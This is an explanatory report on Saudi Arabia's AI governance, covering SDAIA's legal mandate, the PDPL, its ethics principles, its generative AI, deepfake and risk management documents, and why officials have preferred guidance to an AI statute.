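# Saudi Arabia's AI guidance: what SDAIA asks for and why officials have not sought a statute

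## What is SDAIA, and what legal force do its AI documents have?

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the state body that promotes and oversees data and AI in Saudi Arabia. Since 2023 it has issued a growing set of principles, guidelines and frameworks for people who build, buy or use AI systems. The kingdom has no AI statute, so these documents are the closest thing it has to national AI rules. How binding they are depends on the powers the state gave SDAIA and on any other Saudi laws that cover the same system.

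### SDAIA's leadership and mandate

A royal order created SDAIA on 30 August 2019 and linked it directly to the prime minister, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, as he did when SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) came out. He was deputy prime minister then and is prime minister now, so SDAIA now reports to its own chairman. Its president is Abdullah Alghamdi, whom the Saudi newspaper Okaz quoted welcoming the Cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence.

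SDAIA oversees three agencies. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) describes the National Data Management Office as the governance arm and the National Information Center as the operator of national data infrastructure. The National Center for AI handles research and deployment. The same organisation therefore writes the kingdom's AI guidance, runs government data systems and works to spread the technology.

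SDAIA's powers come from Cabinet Resolution 292 of December 2019. SDAIA sets out the relevant clause, article 4(1), at the start of SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), the Arabic text of its AI Ethics Principles. Under that clause SDAIA regulates the data and AI sectors by:

- setting policies, standards and controls for data and AI, and for how to handle them;
- circulating these to the government and non-government bodies concerned;
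- following up compliance with them.

SDAIA must do all of this in accordance with the relevant statutory provisions. The clause gives it no power to fine anyone. The law firm White & Case, in a note published by JD Supra, reads SDAIA's founding order as granting an "overarching power to monitor and regulate AI". That reading is compatible with the clause, which lets SDAIA write rules and check who follows them, but any penalty needs another legal basis.

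SDAIA's promotional role is part of Vision 2030, the programme the government launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. By the official count, 66 of the programme's 96 objectives relate to data and AI. The law firm HSF Kramer says they do so "directly or indirectly". Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law*, omit that qualifier and describe the 66 as objectives "in respect of AI and data". The qualifier matters because an objective in health or transport could be counted merely because data might help to meet it.

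### Which rules bind

A statute is a law enacted by the state, in Saudi Arabia by royal decree, that courts or regulators can enforce. Soft law consists of published principles, guidelines or standards that set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. Regulations and controls fall between the two. A public body issues them under powers granted to it, and they can bind anyone within their scope. A company using AI in the kingdom faces all three at once.

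The statute that matters most is the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which SDAIA administers. It took effect on 14 September 2023, with a year's grace for compliance. (Some lawyers' summaries date it to 2024, when the grace period ended.) It applies to any processing of personal data in Saudi Arabia, by any means, and to organisations abroad that process the data of people living there. As HSF Kramer points out, AI appears nowhere in its text; an AI system comes under it by using personal data. Meenagh and colleagues set out the penalties:

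- for disclosing sensitive data in order to cause harm or gain a personal benefit, up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 3 million riyals (about $800,000), or both;
- for other breaches, a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which can double for a repeat offence.

A court may also confiscate the proceeds of a violation, and individuals can claim compensation.

Public bodies must also follow policies on classifying, sharing and maintaining data, which the National Data Management Office sets and enforces, according to the law firm CMS's survey *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. SDAIA grades government entities on the maturity of their data management through a National Data Index, which Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* lists among SDAIA's regulatory tools. The office's policies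 affect government use of AI because they determine which records an agency may feed into a model.

Other regulators have their own powers. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) works under a 2017 royal order, published as *تنظيم الهيئة الوطنية للأمن السيبراني*. Its Essential Cybersecurity Controls apply to government organisations and to private ones that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure. According to HSF Kramer, an AI system may itself count as critical infrastructure, depending on its use and impact. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission oversees cloud services and data centres. CMS writes that requirements set by the central bank for finance, the Saudi Food and Drug Authority for healthcare and the civil aviation authority increasingly apply to AI.

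The NCA has begun to write about AI specifically, and opened its draft AI Cybersecurity Guidelines to comment from 5 July to 5 August 2026 (NCA, 2026). They cover governance, defence, resilience and third-party security, and extend to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. NCA's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* cites SDAIA's publications in its section on what AI systems are. DGA Group classes the guidelines as non-binding, unlike the Essential Cybersecurity Controls, though it expects them to influence later rules.

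SDAIA's own AI documents come last, and they carry no penalties. They include the AI Ethics Principles, two sets of guidelines on generative AI, guidelines on deepfakes, an AI Adoption Framework and the National AI Risk Management Framework. White & Case notes that SDAIA describes the generative AI guidelines as non-obligatory guidance, but HSF Kramer writes that the government version includes a checklist with which public entities "must comply". A ministry may find it hard to ignore an authority chaired by the prime minister, whatever the document's formal status.

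### A private hospital's diagnostic tool

Suppose a private hospital in Riyadh trains a tool on its patients' records to flag early signs of disease. Health data is sensitive data, so the PDPL applies in full, and it also covers a foreign supplier that processes the records abroad. The hospital must check whether it has to join SDAIA's national register of data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to use personal data. SDAIA issued the register's rules in July 2024, as reported in Alkhafji News' *“سدايا” تطلق اليوم وثيقة القواعد المنظمة للسجل الوطني لجهات التحكم داخل المملكة* (2024).

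Training also raises a question of purpose, because patients gave their details for treatment, not for building software. SDAIA's board has approved general rules for such secondary use, which Okaz describes as a framework for sharing data for research, development and innovation under set controls. The data office's policies for public entities would not normally apply to a private hospital, but they would matter if it sought records from a state hospital.

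| What the hospital should do | Source of the duty | Who can act if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Handle patient records lawfully and assess the impact before processing them | PDPL and its regulations | SDAIA and the courts |
| Apply the Essential Cybersecurity Controls | NCA | NCA, if the hospital owns, operates or hosts critical infrastructure |
| Meet health-sector requirements that cover the tool | Saudi Food and Drug Authority | The same authority |
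| Put a high-risk tool through conformity assessments | AI Ethics Principles | Nobody, by way of penalty |
| Name a responsible AI officer and a system assessor | AI Ethics Principles | Nobody, by way of penalty |
| Score, treat and monitor the tool's risks | National AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, by way of penalty |

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets stated requirements, either before or after it goes into use. The hospital partly decides for itself whether the tool needs one, because SDAIA defines high risk as a high risk to fundamental human rights and, as Meenagh and colleagues observe, gives no examples.

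The impact assessment in the table's top row shows how guidance can be backed by a statute. SDAIA asks for it in the AI Ethics Principles, but ties the request to what the PDPL and its regulations already provide. A hospital that skips the assessment could therefore face penalties under the PDPL.

If the hospital mishandled its records and they leaked, SDAIA could fine it and patients could seek compensation. If the tool instead missed disease more often in women than in men, the hospital would fall short of SDAIA's fairness principle, but the principle itself carries no penalty. The health regulator might act under its own rules. An injured patient would have to rely on general law, with little guidance from the courts, since HSF Kramer reports no published Saudi case law on AI.

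### The dispute over the AI Ethics Principles

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the principles. CMS calls SDAIA's AI documents non-binding "unless linked to other enforceable laws". Meenagh and colleagues agree that the principles are not legally binding, but add that ignoring them could lead to penalties under another law, such as the PDPL. White & Case concludes that compliance is not mandatory, partly because it treats the September 2023 text as a draft. That looks mistaken, because Meenagh and colleagues and LexisNexis' *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved* both describe the text as final.

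Others read the principles as more binding. Legalcommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Ethics Principles 2.0* says that limited-risk and high-risk systems "are required to comply", but also says that the scope seems obligatory in some places and optional in others. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* says the principles "shall apply" to everyone who designs, uses or is affected by AI. Morrison Foerster describes SDAIA's role under the principles as that of a "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority", yet lists the document under principles, studies and recommendations.

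Both camps can cite SDAIA's Arabic text. Parts of it are worded as obligations. It defines an adopting entity as any public or private body, or individual, that must comply with the ethics. High-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments before and after, and systems that pose an unacceptable risk are not permitted. But the chapter headed "compliance" contains only two mechanisms, optional registration and "motivational badges", which SDAIA may award to show how mature an organisation's practices are. Compliance is measured through that registration, so an organisation that never registers receives no score.

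The accounts also differ on SDAIA's powers of inspection. Meenagh and colleagues report that it can audit and investigate with the help of other regulators. The Arabic chapter on roles does not list audits or investigations among SDAIA's tasks, which are to update the principles, plan their adoption, give advice, measure compliance through registration and coordinate with other government bodies.

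CMS's description therefore fits the consequences better, even though "required to comply" is a fair reading of individual sentences. The principles can gain force in two ways. First, SDAIA tells operators of high-risk systems to follow both the ethics principles and the relevant legal requirements, which include statutes like the PDPL. Second, SDAIA may work with government bodies to apply the principles in the sectors they supervise, so a health or finance regulator could write one into its own binding rules.

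SDAIA's intent is unclear from its revisions between 2022 and 2023. Legalcommunity MENA notes that SDAIA removed a limited waiver from parts of the framework, which the earlier version had allowed. But the final version also added the optional registration and the badges, according to LexisNexis, and so SDAIA's only system of measurement is voluntary.

### Dates, and the absence of an AI statute

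The main documents appeared in this order:

- September 2022: SDAIA opened its draft AI Ethics Principles to consultation, as reported in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022).
- September 2023: SDAIA issued the final principles, in the same month that the PDPL took effect.
- January 2024: SDAIA issued generative AI guidelines for government and for the public.
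- September 2024: SDAIA issued the AI Adoption Framework.
- 3 April 2026: SDAIA opened consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*.
- 14 July 2026: Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch of the National AI Risk Management Framework. The document itself dates from April, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*.
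- July 2026: SDAIA consulted on a draft AI-First Policy for government entities.
- 6 November 2026: the kingdom set out AI principles for the media, as reported in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026).

Abdulrahman Alhabib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, told Al-Eqtisadiah in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia has more than 12 AI governance tools (*السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026).

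None of them is a statute. As of early December 2026 Saudi Arabia has enacted no AI law, and CMS finds no draft, consultation or timetable for one. Despite its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 deals with hosting foreign data in the kingdom, and it remains unenacted. Two legal texts of 2026 touch on AI without regulating it generally. A new Copyright Law, described in Baker McKenzie's *New Copyright Law Modernises KSA IP Framework* (2026), came into force on 12 August and takes account of AI among other digital technologies. Earlier that month the Cabinet approved the "statute" of a UNESCO-sponsored research centre on AI ethics in Riyadh. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) makes clear that this text is the centre's charter.

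## What do the documents ask people to do?

SDAIA addresses its AI guidance to almost everyone who encounters AI, from ministries to people who receive a suspicious video call. The AI Ethics Principles cover all kinds of AI systems, and the later documents deal with particular technologies or give organisations procedures to follow. None of the documents sets its own penalties.

### AI Ethics Principles

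Law firms disagree on the version number of the final text of September 2023. Meenagh and colleagues, who cite it page by page, call it Version 1.0, and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) calls it the first version. Baker McKenzie and Legalcommunity MENA call it 2.0, counting the 2022 text as the first. Version 1.0 is the better label because the 2022 text was a consultation draft.

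The seven principles are broad:

- **Fairness:** remove bias, discrimination and stigmatisation from a system's design, data and use.
- **Privacy and security:** protect the data a system collects and prevent breaches.
- **Humanity:** build systems that respect human rights and the kingdom's cultural values.
- **Social and environmental benefits:** contribute to social and environmental progress, and avoid harming people.
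- **Reliability and safety:** make sure a system meets its specification and behaves as its designers intended.
- **Transparency and explainability:** let the people affected learn how a system reached its decision.
- **Accountability and responsibility:** hold the people behind a system responsible for its effects, including unintended ones.

Alongside these general aims, SDAIA prohibits using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour. Developers also may not design systems that profile individuals or communities unless a sector regulator's code of ethics allows it or their organisation's compliance officer approves, so an organisation can exempt itself from this ban.

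What else an organisation should do depends on which of four risk levels its system falls under. Meenagh and colleagues give the examples that SDAIA uses:

| Risk level | SDAIA's example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | A spam filter | No restrictions; SDAIA recommends following the principles |
| Limited | Technical programs relating to function, development and performance | The principles apply |
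| High | None | The principles and relevant laws apply, with conformity assessments before and after |
| Unacceptable | Social profiling, exploiting children, distorting behaviour | SDAIA does not allow the system |

The middle of this scale is hard to use. The example for limited risk could describe most software, and high risk has no example, so a company with a recruitment tool or a customer-service chatbot has little to compare it with. SDAIA also gives no details of the conformity assessments, though it describes other checks, including an ethical impact assessment and a fairness assessment. Social profiling appears under unacceptable risk, yet a compliance officer may approve some profiling, and the principles do not clearly distinguish the two.

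SDAIA divides a system's life into four stages and sets controls for each principle at every stage. A bank building a model to decide on loans would go through them roughly as follows:

1. **Plan and design.** The bank decides who is responsible for the model's outcomes and designs it to cope with uncertain conditions.
2. **Prepare input data.** It checks the quality of its data, records where the data came from and removes sensitive features where possible.
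3. **Build and validate.** It tests how the model handles unusual cases and compares the results for different groups of applicants.
4. **Deploy and monitor.** It keeps a person in charge of high-impact decisions and sets alerts for when performance slips.

The controls on data and fairness can conflict. If the bank deletes every record of applicants' sex, it can no longer check directly whether the model treats women worse than men. To run that check, it would need to keep the records separate from the training data and use them only for testing.

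SDAIA would also ask more of the bank here than the PDPL requires. Credit and location data count as sensitive under the principles but not under the PDPL, although other controls apply to credit data. For each stage, SDAIA provides a checklist of questions, such as whether the designers chose the right level of human oversight, and marks which items bind third parties.

The principles ask an organisation to divide the work among four people. Its head or chief data officer is responsible for AI ethics and is SDAIA's first contact. A compliance officer sets the strategy and checks that projects meet other national rules, a responsible AI officer runs the work day to day, and an AI system assessor audits the systems. The organisation appoints all four, including the assessor who audits it. This arrangement suits a ministry or a bank better than a small business, and makes little sense for a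 lone developer, whom the principles also cover.

The four risk levels were the main addition to the 2022 draft. According to LexisNexis, the final text also asks for continuous monitoring after launch and lists ISO 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, among its tools. SDAIA added data protection methods too, such as collecting only the data a system needs.

### Generative AI guidelines

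SDAIA wrote one set of generative AI guidelines for government entities and another for the public. White & Case, in JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, dates both to 1 January 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities* (2024) dates the government version to 10 January. Arab News' *Saudi data chiefs issue new guidelines on safe use of generative AI* (2024) appeared two days later.

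Both sets of guidelines draw on the 2023 principles. Gad (2024), in *SDAIA unveils guidelines on generative AI safe use*, lists fairness, reliability, transparency and accountability among the subjects they share, and says the guidelines complement existing rules on privacy, security and intellectual property. The practical advice differs between the two sets because their readers face different risks.

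SDAIA's guidance for officials mainly concerns government data. According to CMS, SDAIA asks them to check how data is classified before using it with a generative tool, observe the limits on restricted data and have a person review the results. SDAIA also sets out principles for using generative AI in critical decisions and gives each entity's data office a role in ethical and legal oversight.

SDAIA wrote the public version for companies, non-profit organisations and individuals, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*. This version puts more weight on how people use the output. SDAIA asks users to check that generated material is accurate, watermark it and avoid using it to deceive or harm. It also includes copyright precautions and example scenarios.

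Under the government version, a tax official who wants a chatbot to draft a reply to a taxpayer must first check whether the taxpayer's file may go into that tool, and someone must read the reply before it goes out. A shop owner who generates an advertisement has no classified file to protect, but should check the advertisement's claims, label the image as generated and avoid copying someone else's work.

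Human review is the weakest of these safeguards to rely on alone. An official who approves a hundred drafts a day will miss errors that a colleague with five drafts and the original files would catch. Watermarks are also limited, because the people most likely to cause harm have little reason to add them.

### Deepfakes Guidelines

SDAIA published its deepfake guidelines in May 2025 under the number SDAIA-P119. It had consulted on a draft from 18 September to 11 October 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened Consultation on SDAIA Deepfakes Guidelines*, 2024). During the consultation, *Saudi Authority Issues Deepfake Guidelines to Address Risks and Promote Ethical Use* (Werner, 2024) reported the draft as if the guidelines had already been issued. The guidelines received fresh publicity a year after they were published.

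MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes* treats the 2026 announcement as an update to the earlier guidance. But Arab News' *SDAIA issues deepfakes guidelines to regulate responsible AI use* (2026) took its details from the May 2025 document, under the same title, so May 2025 is the safer date for the contents described here.

SDAIA accepts some uses of deepfakes, such as restoring the voices of people with motor neurone disease, making an actor look younger with the actor's consent, and preserving endangered dialects. The uses it considers harmful are impostor scams, sexual or compromising material made without consent, and disinformation. In one case it cites, fraudsters impersonated a senior executive on a video call and persuaded an employee to transfer a large sum.

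The advice varies by audience:

- **Developers** should follow data protection law, let people ask for their likeness to be removed from training data, and embed unobtrusive watermarks in what their tools produce. They should also keep people involved at critical stages of training and deployment.
- **Content creators** should get explicit consent before using anyone's likeness, keep records of it that an auditor could check, and put visible, tamper-resistant watermarks on synthetic content. They may not use deepfakes for fraud, impersonation or defamation.
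- **Consumers** should look at where a message came from, examine the sound and picture for faults, and then use detection tools or records of the content's origin.
- **Regulators** should monitor platforms, concentrating on finance, politics and impersonation, and approve deepfake technologies before companies sell them. Penalties should reflect how serious, deliberate and frequent the misuse is.

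The labelling advice may have become stricter after the consultation. Werner reports that the draft let creators use visible or digital watermarks, whereas Arab News describes visible marks as a requirement for all synthetic content. A visible mark helps ordinary viewers, but it would also appear across a film that uses a de-aged actor with full consent. SDAIA allows lighter sanctions for minimal or incidental uses.

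The tips for spotting fakes by eye will probably become less useful as fakes improve. SDAIA tells people to look for odd blinking, uneven lighting and lips that lag behind the sound, but it also warns of almost perfect voice scams and entirely fabricated meetings. Checking the source, for instance by calling the supposed executive back on a known number, does not depend on visible flaws in the fake.

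The deepfake guidelines ask victims to save the evidence, report the content to the platform and notify the authorities through the Kollona Amn app or the interior ministry's cybercrime unit. Victims should also report financial fraud to the central bank. The advice to regulators is harder to carry out, because guidelines cannot create a licensing system, and a regulator would need legal powers to approve deepfake tools before sale.

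### AI Adoption Framework

SDAIA presented the AI Adoption Framework at its third Global AI Summit in September 2024, according to Ajel News' *SDAIA Launches AI Framework to Promote Ethical, Responsible Use of Advanced Technologies* (2024). The framework sets out steps for bringing AI into an organisation and describes four levels of maturity, so that an organisation can judge its progress and what to work on next. Chambers gives the aim as "optimal and responsible AI adoption".

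At the same summit, SDAIA announced that 23 government entities had set up AI offices. An AI office gives a ministry a team that can choose projects and apply the other guidance to them.

An organisation's maturity ranking does not measure the risk of its AI systems. An organisation with skilled staff, good data and many working systems could rank as mature and still run a dangerous one. The framework therefore cannot replace an assessment of each system.

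### National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA's 2026 framework provides that assessment. It applies to government and private organisations of any size or sector and focuses on high-impact systems, including large language models. An earlier US government market note for American companies, *Saudi Arabia ICT*, said the consultation draft set out "compliance requirements" for developers and deployers. Gowling WLG describes the published text as a management tool that sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models.

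Accounts differ on the number of phases. Gowling WLG lists five, while Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* gives four because it combines identifying risks with assessing them. The work is the same either way:

1. **Set the context.** The organisation describes the system's purpose, users, data and permitted uses, and where a person must check its work.
2. **Identify the risks.** It looks for possible harms and records the source of each, whether anyone would cause it deliberately, and whether it would arise before or after launch.
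3. **Assess the risks.** It scores each one for likelihood and impact.
4. **Treat the risks.** It avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk, gives every safeguard an owner and a deadline, and scores what remains. It then decides whether to launch, limit or stop the system.
5. **Monitor and review.** It watches for errors and changes in performance, handles incidents and repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes.

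Transferring a risk through insurance or a supplier's contract does not relieve the organisation of its own duties.

Reports also disagree about the seven types of risk. Okaz's list closely follows the ethics principles, with headings such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Gowling WLG's list is organised more by what can go wrong, including misinformation, deliberate misuse, people relying too heavily on a system, and job losses. Gowling WLG covers the framework in much more detail, so its list is probably the more reliable guide to the method.

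#### How the score works

Likelihood and impact each have four levels, numbered 1 to 4. Multiplying the two numbers gives the risk score:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely: 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely: 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
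| Near-certain: 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

SDAIA reserves "catastrophic" impact for the worst harms, such as threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights or large leaks of sensitive data. If such a harm is rare, its score (likelihood times impact) is 1 × 4 = 4, which is only "medium". A minor harm that is almost certain also scores 4 × 1 = 4. Even a threat to public safety with a 40% chance of happening within the year scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is "high", not "catastrophic".

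These results follow from treating ranks as if they were quantities. A near-certain event is more than 50 times as probable as a rare one, but its likelihood number is only four times as large. The impact numbers understate the differences between harms in the same way. Suppose a minor nuisance would do 1 unit of damage and a data leak would do 10,000. If the leak has a 0.5% chance of happening and the nuisance an 80% chance, their expected damages are 50 units and 0.8 units. The leak's expected damage is over 60 times as large, yet the two receive the same score.

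The score also has no number for uncertainty about how a model will behave in practice, although SDAIA's definition of risk combines that uncertainty with the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation has to allow for the uncertainty when it chooses the likelihood, which is hardest with a new system that has no record of past failures.

SDAIA's method is not unusual. The Australian government's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which uses five levels for each factor, also rates a rare but severe harm as medium. Such tables help managers sort a long list of risks and explain their priorities, but they are a poor basis for deciding to accept a rare catastrophe. SDAIA lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so a cautious one could require senior approval for any risk with a catastrophic impact, whatever its score.

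#### The report-drafting example

SDAIA illustrates the method with the example of a government office that uses a language model to help staff draft internal reports, memos and meeting summaries. The office has already limited the danger by running the model on internal or approved government infrastructure, allowing staff to enter only non-sensitive, unclassified information, and having a person review every draft before anyone uses it.

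The assessment still finds eight risks and rates them all medium. Gowling WLG sees this as proof that a careful process can document even a tool that looks harmless. The example shows an office how to fill in each phase, but it is a weak test of the scoring. Medium covers seven of the table's 16 cells, so the office cannot tell from the label alone which of the eight risks to deal with first. A rare but catastrophic failure in a hospital or a power station would also be rated medium, like the risks of this drafting assistant.

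## What reasons do Saudi officials give for relying on guidance?

Saudi officials often explain why AI needs governance, but rarely why that governance should take the form of guidance. The law firm CMS writes that the kingdom puts soft law ahead of statutory intervention, but this is the firm's own description of what the government does. The clearest official statement about holding back legislation dates from July 2025 and probably came from outside SDAIA. The other reasons below are aims that guidance might serve, and it is an inference that officials chose guidance to serve them.

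| Reason | Who gave it | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Attract investment | SDAIA, in its 2020 strategy | Aim stated; preference for guidance inferred |
| Wait for global agreement | A minister, probably Haitham AlOhali, July 2025 | Stated |
| Compete with other countries | SDAIA president Abdullah Alghamdi, 2024 and 2026 | Aim stated; preference for guidance inferred |
| Keep pace with the technology | Alghamdi, December 2024 and September 2026 | Method stated; preference over a statute inferred |
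| Reward good practice and build trust | Alghamdi, December 2024; adviser Abdulrahman Alhabib, September 2026 | Aim stated; preference for guidance inferred |

### Attracting investment

SDAIA made the investment case in its national strategy of October 2020. It wanted to draw data and AI companies to the kingdom with "attractive and business-friendly policies" and "minimum red-tape". It hoped that by 2030 the sector would attract about 30 billion riyals ($8 billion) of foreign direct investment and 45 billion riyals ($12 billion) of local investment, and would have some 300 start-ups.

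The strategy's third objective is nonetheless to "enact the most welcoming legislation" for data and AI businesses. SDAIA also wrote that investors need a stable regulatory framework, and made "high maturity of legislative aspects" one of its targets for 2030. It wanted light rules, some of them in legislation, that would be both flexible and stable. That is hard to achieve with guidance alone, because SDAIA can revise a guideline quickly and investors cannot count on it staying the same.

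The government has already proposed a statute for one group of investors. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan said at Davos in January 2025 that Saudi Arabia was working on rules for "data embassies". A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. Estonia set the precedent in 2017 through an agreement with Luxembourg.

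The communications regulator published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. The draft is meant to encourage foreign investment in data centres, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub, which CMS calls private, extended and virtual. O'Connell notes in *KSA* that "AI" appears only in the draft's title, and that the text refers to "advanced technologies".

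Whether investors want fewer rules or clearer ones depends on what they stand to lose. A European bank thinking of storing customer records near Riyadh needs to know whether a Saudi authority could order the data centre to hand them over. A guideline cannot settle that, because it does not bind a court. A start-up deciding how to test a chatbot for bias may prefer a guideline, which it can adapt to its product. But if the chatbot gave a customer ruinous advice, the start-up would want to know who was liable, and SDAIA's guidance leaves that to general law.

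The investment argument is therefore strong for technical methods and weak for liability. This is consistent with SDAIA's more recent thinking, as Gowling WLG writes that the National AI Risk Management Framework rests on the idea that good governance allows large AI investments to go ahead safely. On that view, rules can attract money as well as deter it. Investors also consider factors other than rules, and Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) lists three in its headline.

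The draft law has not yet given foreign hosts the certainty it offers. The consultation was due to close on 14 May 2025, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). Across Africa News' blog post *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described the draft as still under review in June 2026, and an undated CMS guide also lists it as not yet in force. Supporters of guidance could fairly point to this delay, since SDAIA issued its risk management framework in the meantime.

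### Waiting for agreement abroad

On 9 July 2025 a Saudi minister told a UN-organised conference that the kingdom would wait for global consensus before introducing its own AI legislation. That consensus would have to cover how to regulate AI while maintaining sovereignty. In the meantime, the kingdom would offer computing power to the region and the world (Hersey, 2025, *Saudi Arabia awaiting global AI consensus before regulating, minister says*).

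The speaker was probably Haitham AlOhali, vice minister of communications and information technology. The listing for AI for Good's *Crafting a well-balanced, pro-innovation regulatory framework* names him as a speaker, in conversation with a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, and the subject matches the reported remarks. AI for Good is a conference series run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The speaker could also have been his minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who spoke in Geneva that week at the ITU's 160th anniversary, according to MCIT's *Saudi Minister Alswaha Stresses the Importance of Decisive Action* (2025). Neither man works for SDAIA, so the remark is evidence of government thinking but not necessarily of SDAIA's.

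Waiting to legislate makes commercial sense for a country that wants to sell computing power abroad. If Saudi Arabia passed a law now and its customers' governments later agreed on a different model, companies might have to comply with both. The kingdom is also taking part in international talks on AI governance. It attended its first meeting as a member of the Global Partnership on AI in June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026). A month later, Alswaha led a delegation that included Alghamdi to a UN dialogue on AI governance, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

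Nobody has said what would count as consensus, so someone harmed by an AI system in Riyadh cannot tell how long the wait for a statute will be. Governments could agree on broad principles and still disagree for decades about penalties, and the concern for sovereignty makes a detailed agreement less likely.

Saudi Arabia passed its data protection law, the PDPL, without waiting for common global standards. Eight months after it took effect, Alghamdi was still calling for data protection laws to be standardised globally. The kingdom could do the same with AI, perhaps starting with duties that most countries would be unlikely to reject, such as reporting serious accidents.

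Tee Wee Ang, a specialist in the ethics of science and technology at UNESCO, says in Arab News' *Frankly Speaking* (2026) that good oversight takes more than legislation and that it is too early to conclude that AI has outpaced governments. But he also says that governments cannot afford to move slowly.

### Competitiveness and the pace of change

Alghamdi presents AI as a competition that Saudi Arabia has to win. At the 2024 GREAT FUTURES conference on Saudi-British trade in Riyadh, he said that leadership in AI was about competitive advantage, "an urgent necessity rather than an option", as Zawya reported. At the 2026 India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he described a national strategy with three pillars: skills, an AI ecosystem and governance. According to InDiplomacy (2026), the governance pillar would rest on a national framework aligned with international standards and would make AI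 use responsible and measurable.

Neither speech, as reported, contains an argument against a statute. Some would argue against one on the assumption that legal duties slow companies down, but uncertainty about liability slows buyers too. For example, a hospital manager who cannot tell who would pay for a missed diagnosis may put off buying an AI diagnostic tool.

Alghamdi came closer to defending guidance at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh on 16 December 2024. The moderator, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of King Saud University, asked how the kingdom balanced governance with innovation. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *High-Level Session 3* (2024), he answered that AI was evolving rapidly and that the Saudi approach was "continuous monitoring" combined with "intervening with the right governance tools". That is, SDAIA watches for new problems and publishes documents about them. He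 gave the deepfake and generative AI guidelines as examples.

He returned to the theme on 14 September 2026, at a press briefing for UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh. He said the aim was to match innovation with governance that preserves the human role without slowing innovation down. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that he also warned of the risks of handing influential decisions to AI systems without enough oversight and controls.

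Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, who heads an AI centre in Morocco, also argued against early legislation at the 2024 forum. She said that ChatGPT had forced the EU to reconsider years of work on its AI Act, and that writing regulation takes much longer than developing a new model. ChatGPT did disrupt the EU's work, but she also doubted whether the Act would arrive in 2025, although it had already entered into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over several years.

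Guidance also lags behind the technology, though usually by less than a statute does. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and SDAIA's generative AI guidelines followed 14 months later. Alghamdi told the forum that SDAIA had introduced its deepfake guidelines, but the final version did not come out until May 2025, about eight months after the consultation opened. The PDPL took longer. The government issued it in 2021 and amended it before it took effect in 2023.

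A statute could set a few lasting duties, penalties for breaking them and a right to complain, and leave SDAIA to update the technical standards as they go out of date. The PDPL already works this way, with SDAIA issuing the implementing regulations. The pace of change is a good reason to keep advice on watermarks or model testing out of a statute, but it does not explain why no statute backs that advice.

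### Incentives and trust

At the same forum, Alghamdi said that the "beauty" of the national ethics framework was its incentive programme, in which organisations register on a platform, complete surveys and receive badges that reflect their maturity. He did not compare the badges with fines, but a government might prefer badges because they give organisations a reason to describe their practices to SDAIA, whereas expecting a fine gives them a reason to hide faulty systems.

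Incentives can improve the practices of willing organisations, but they do little about the ones most likely to cause harm. A careful bank may register because it expects to do well, but a careless lender can decline and lose only a badge. Organisations that do register also have a reason to rate themselves too highly in the surveys.

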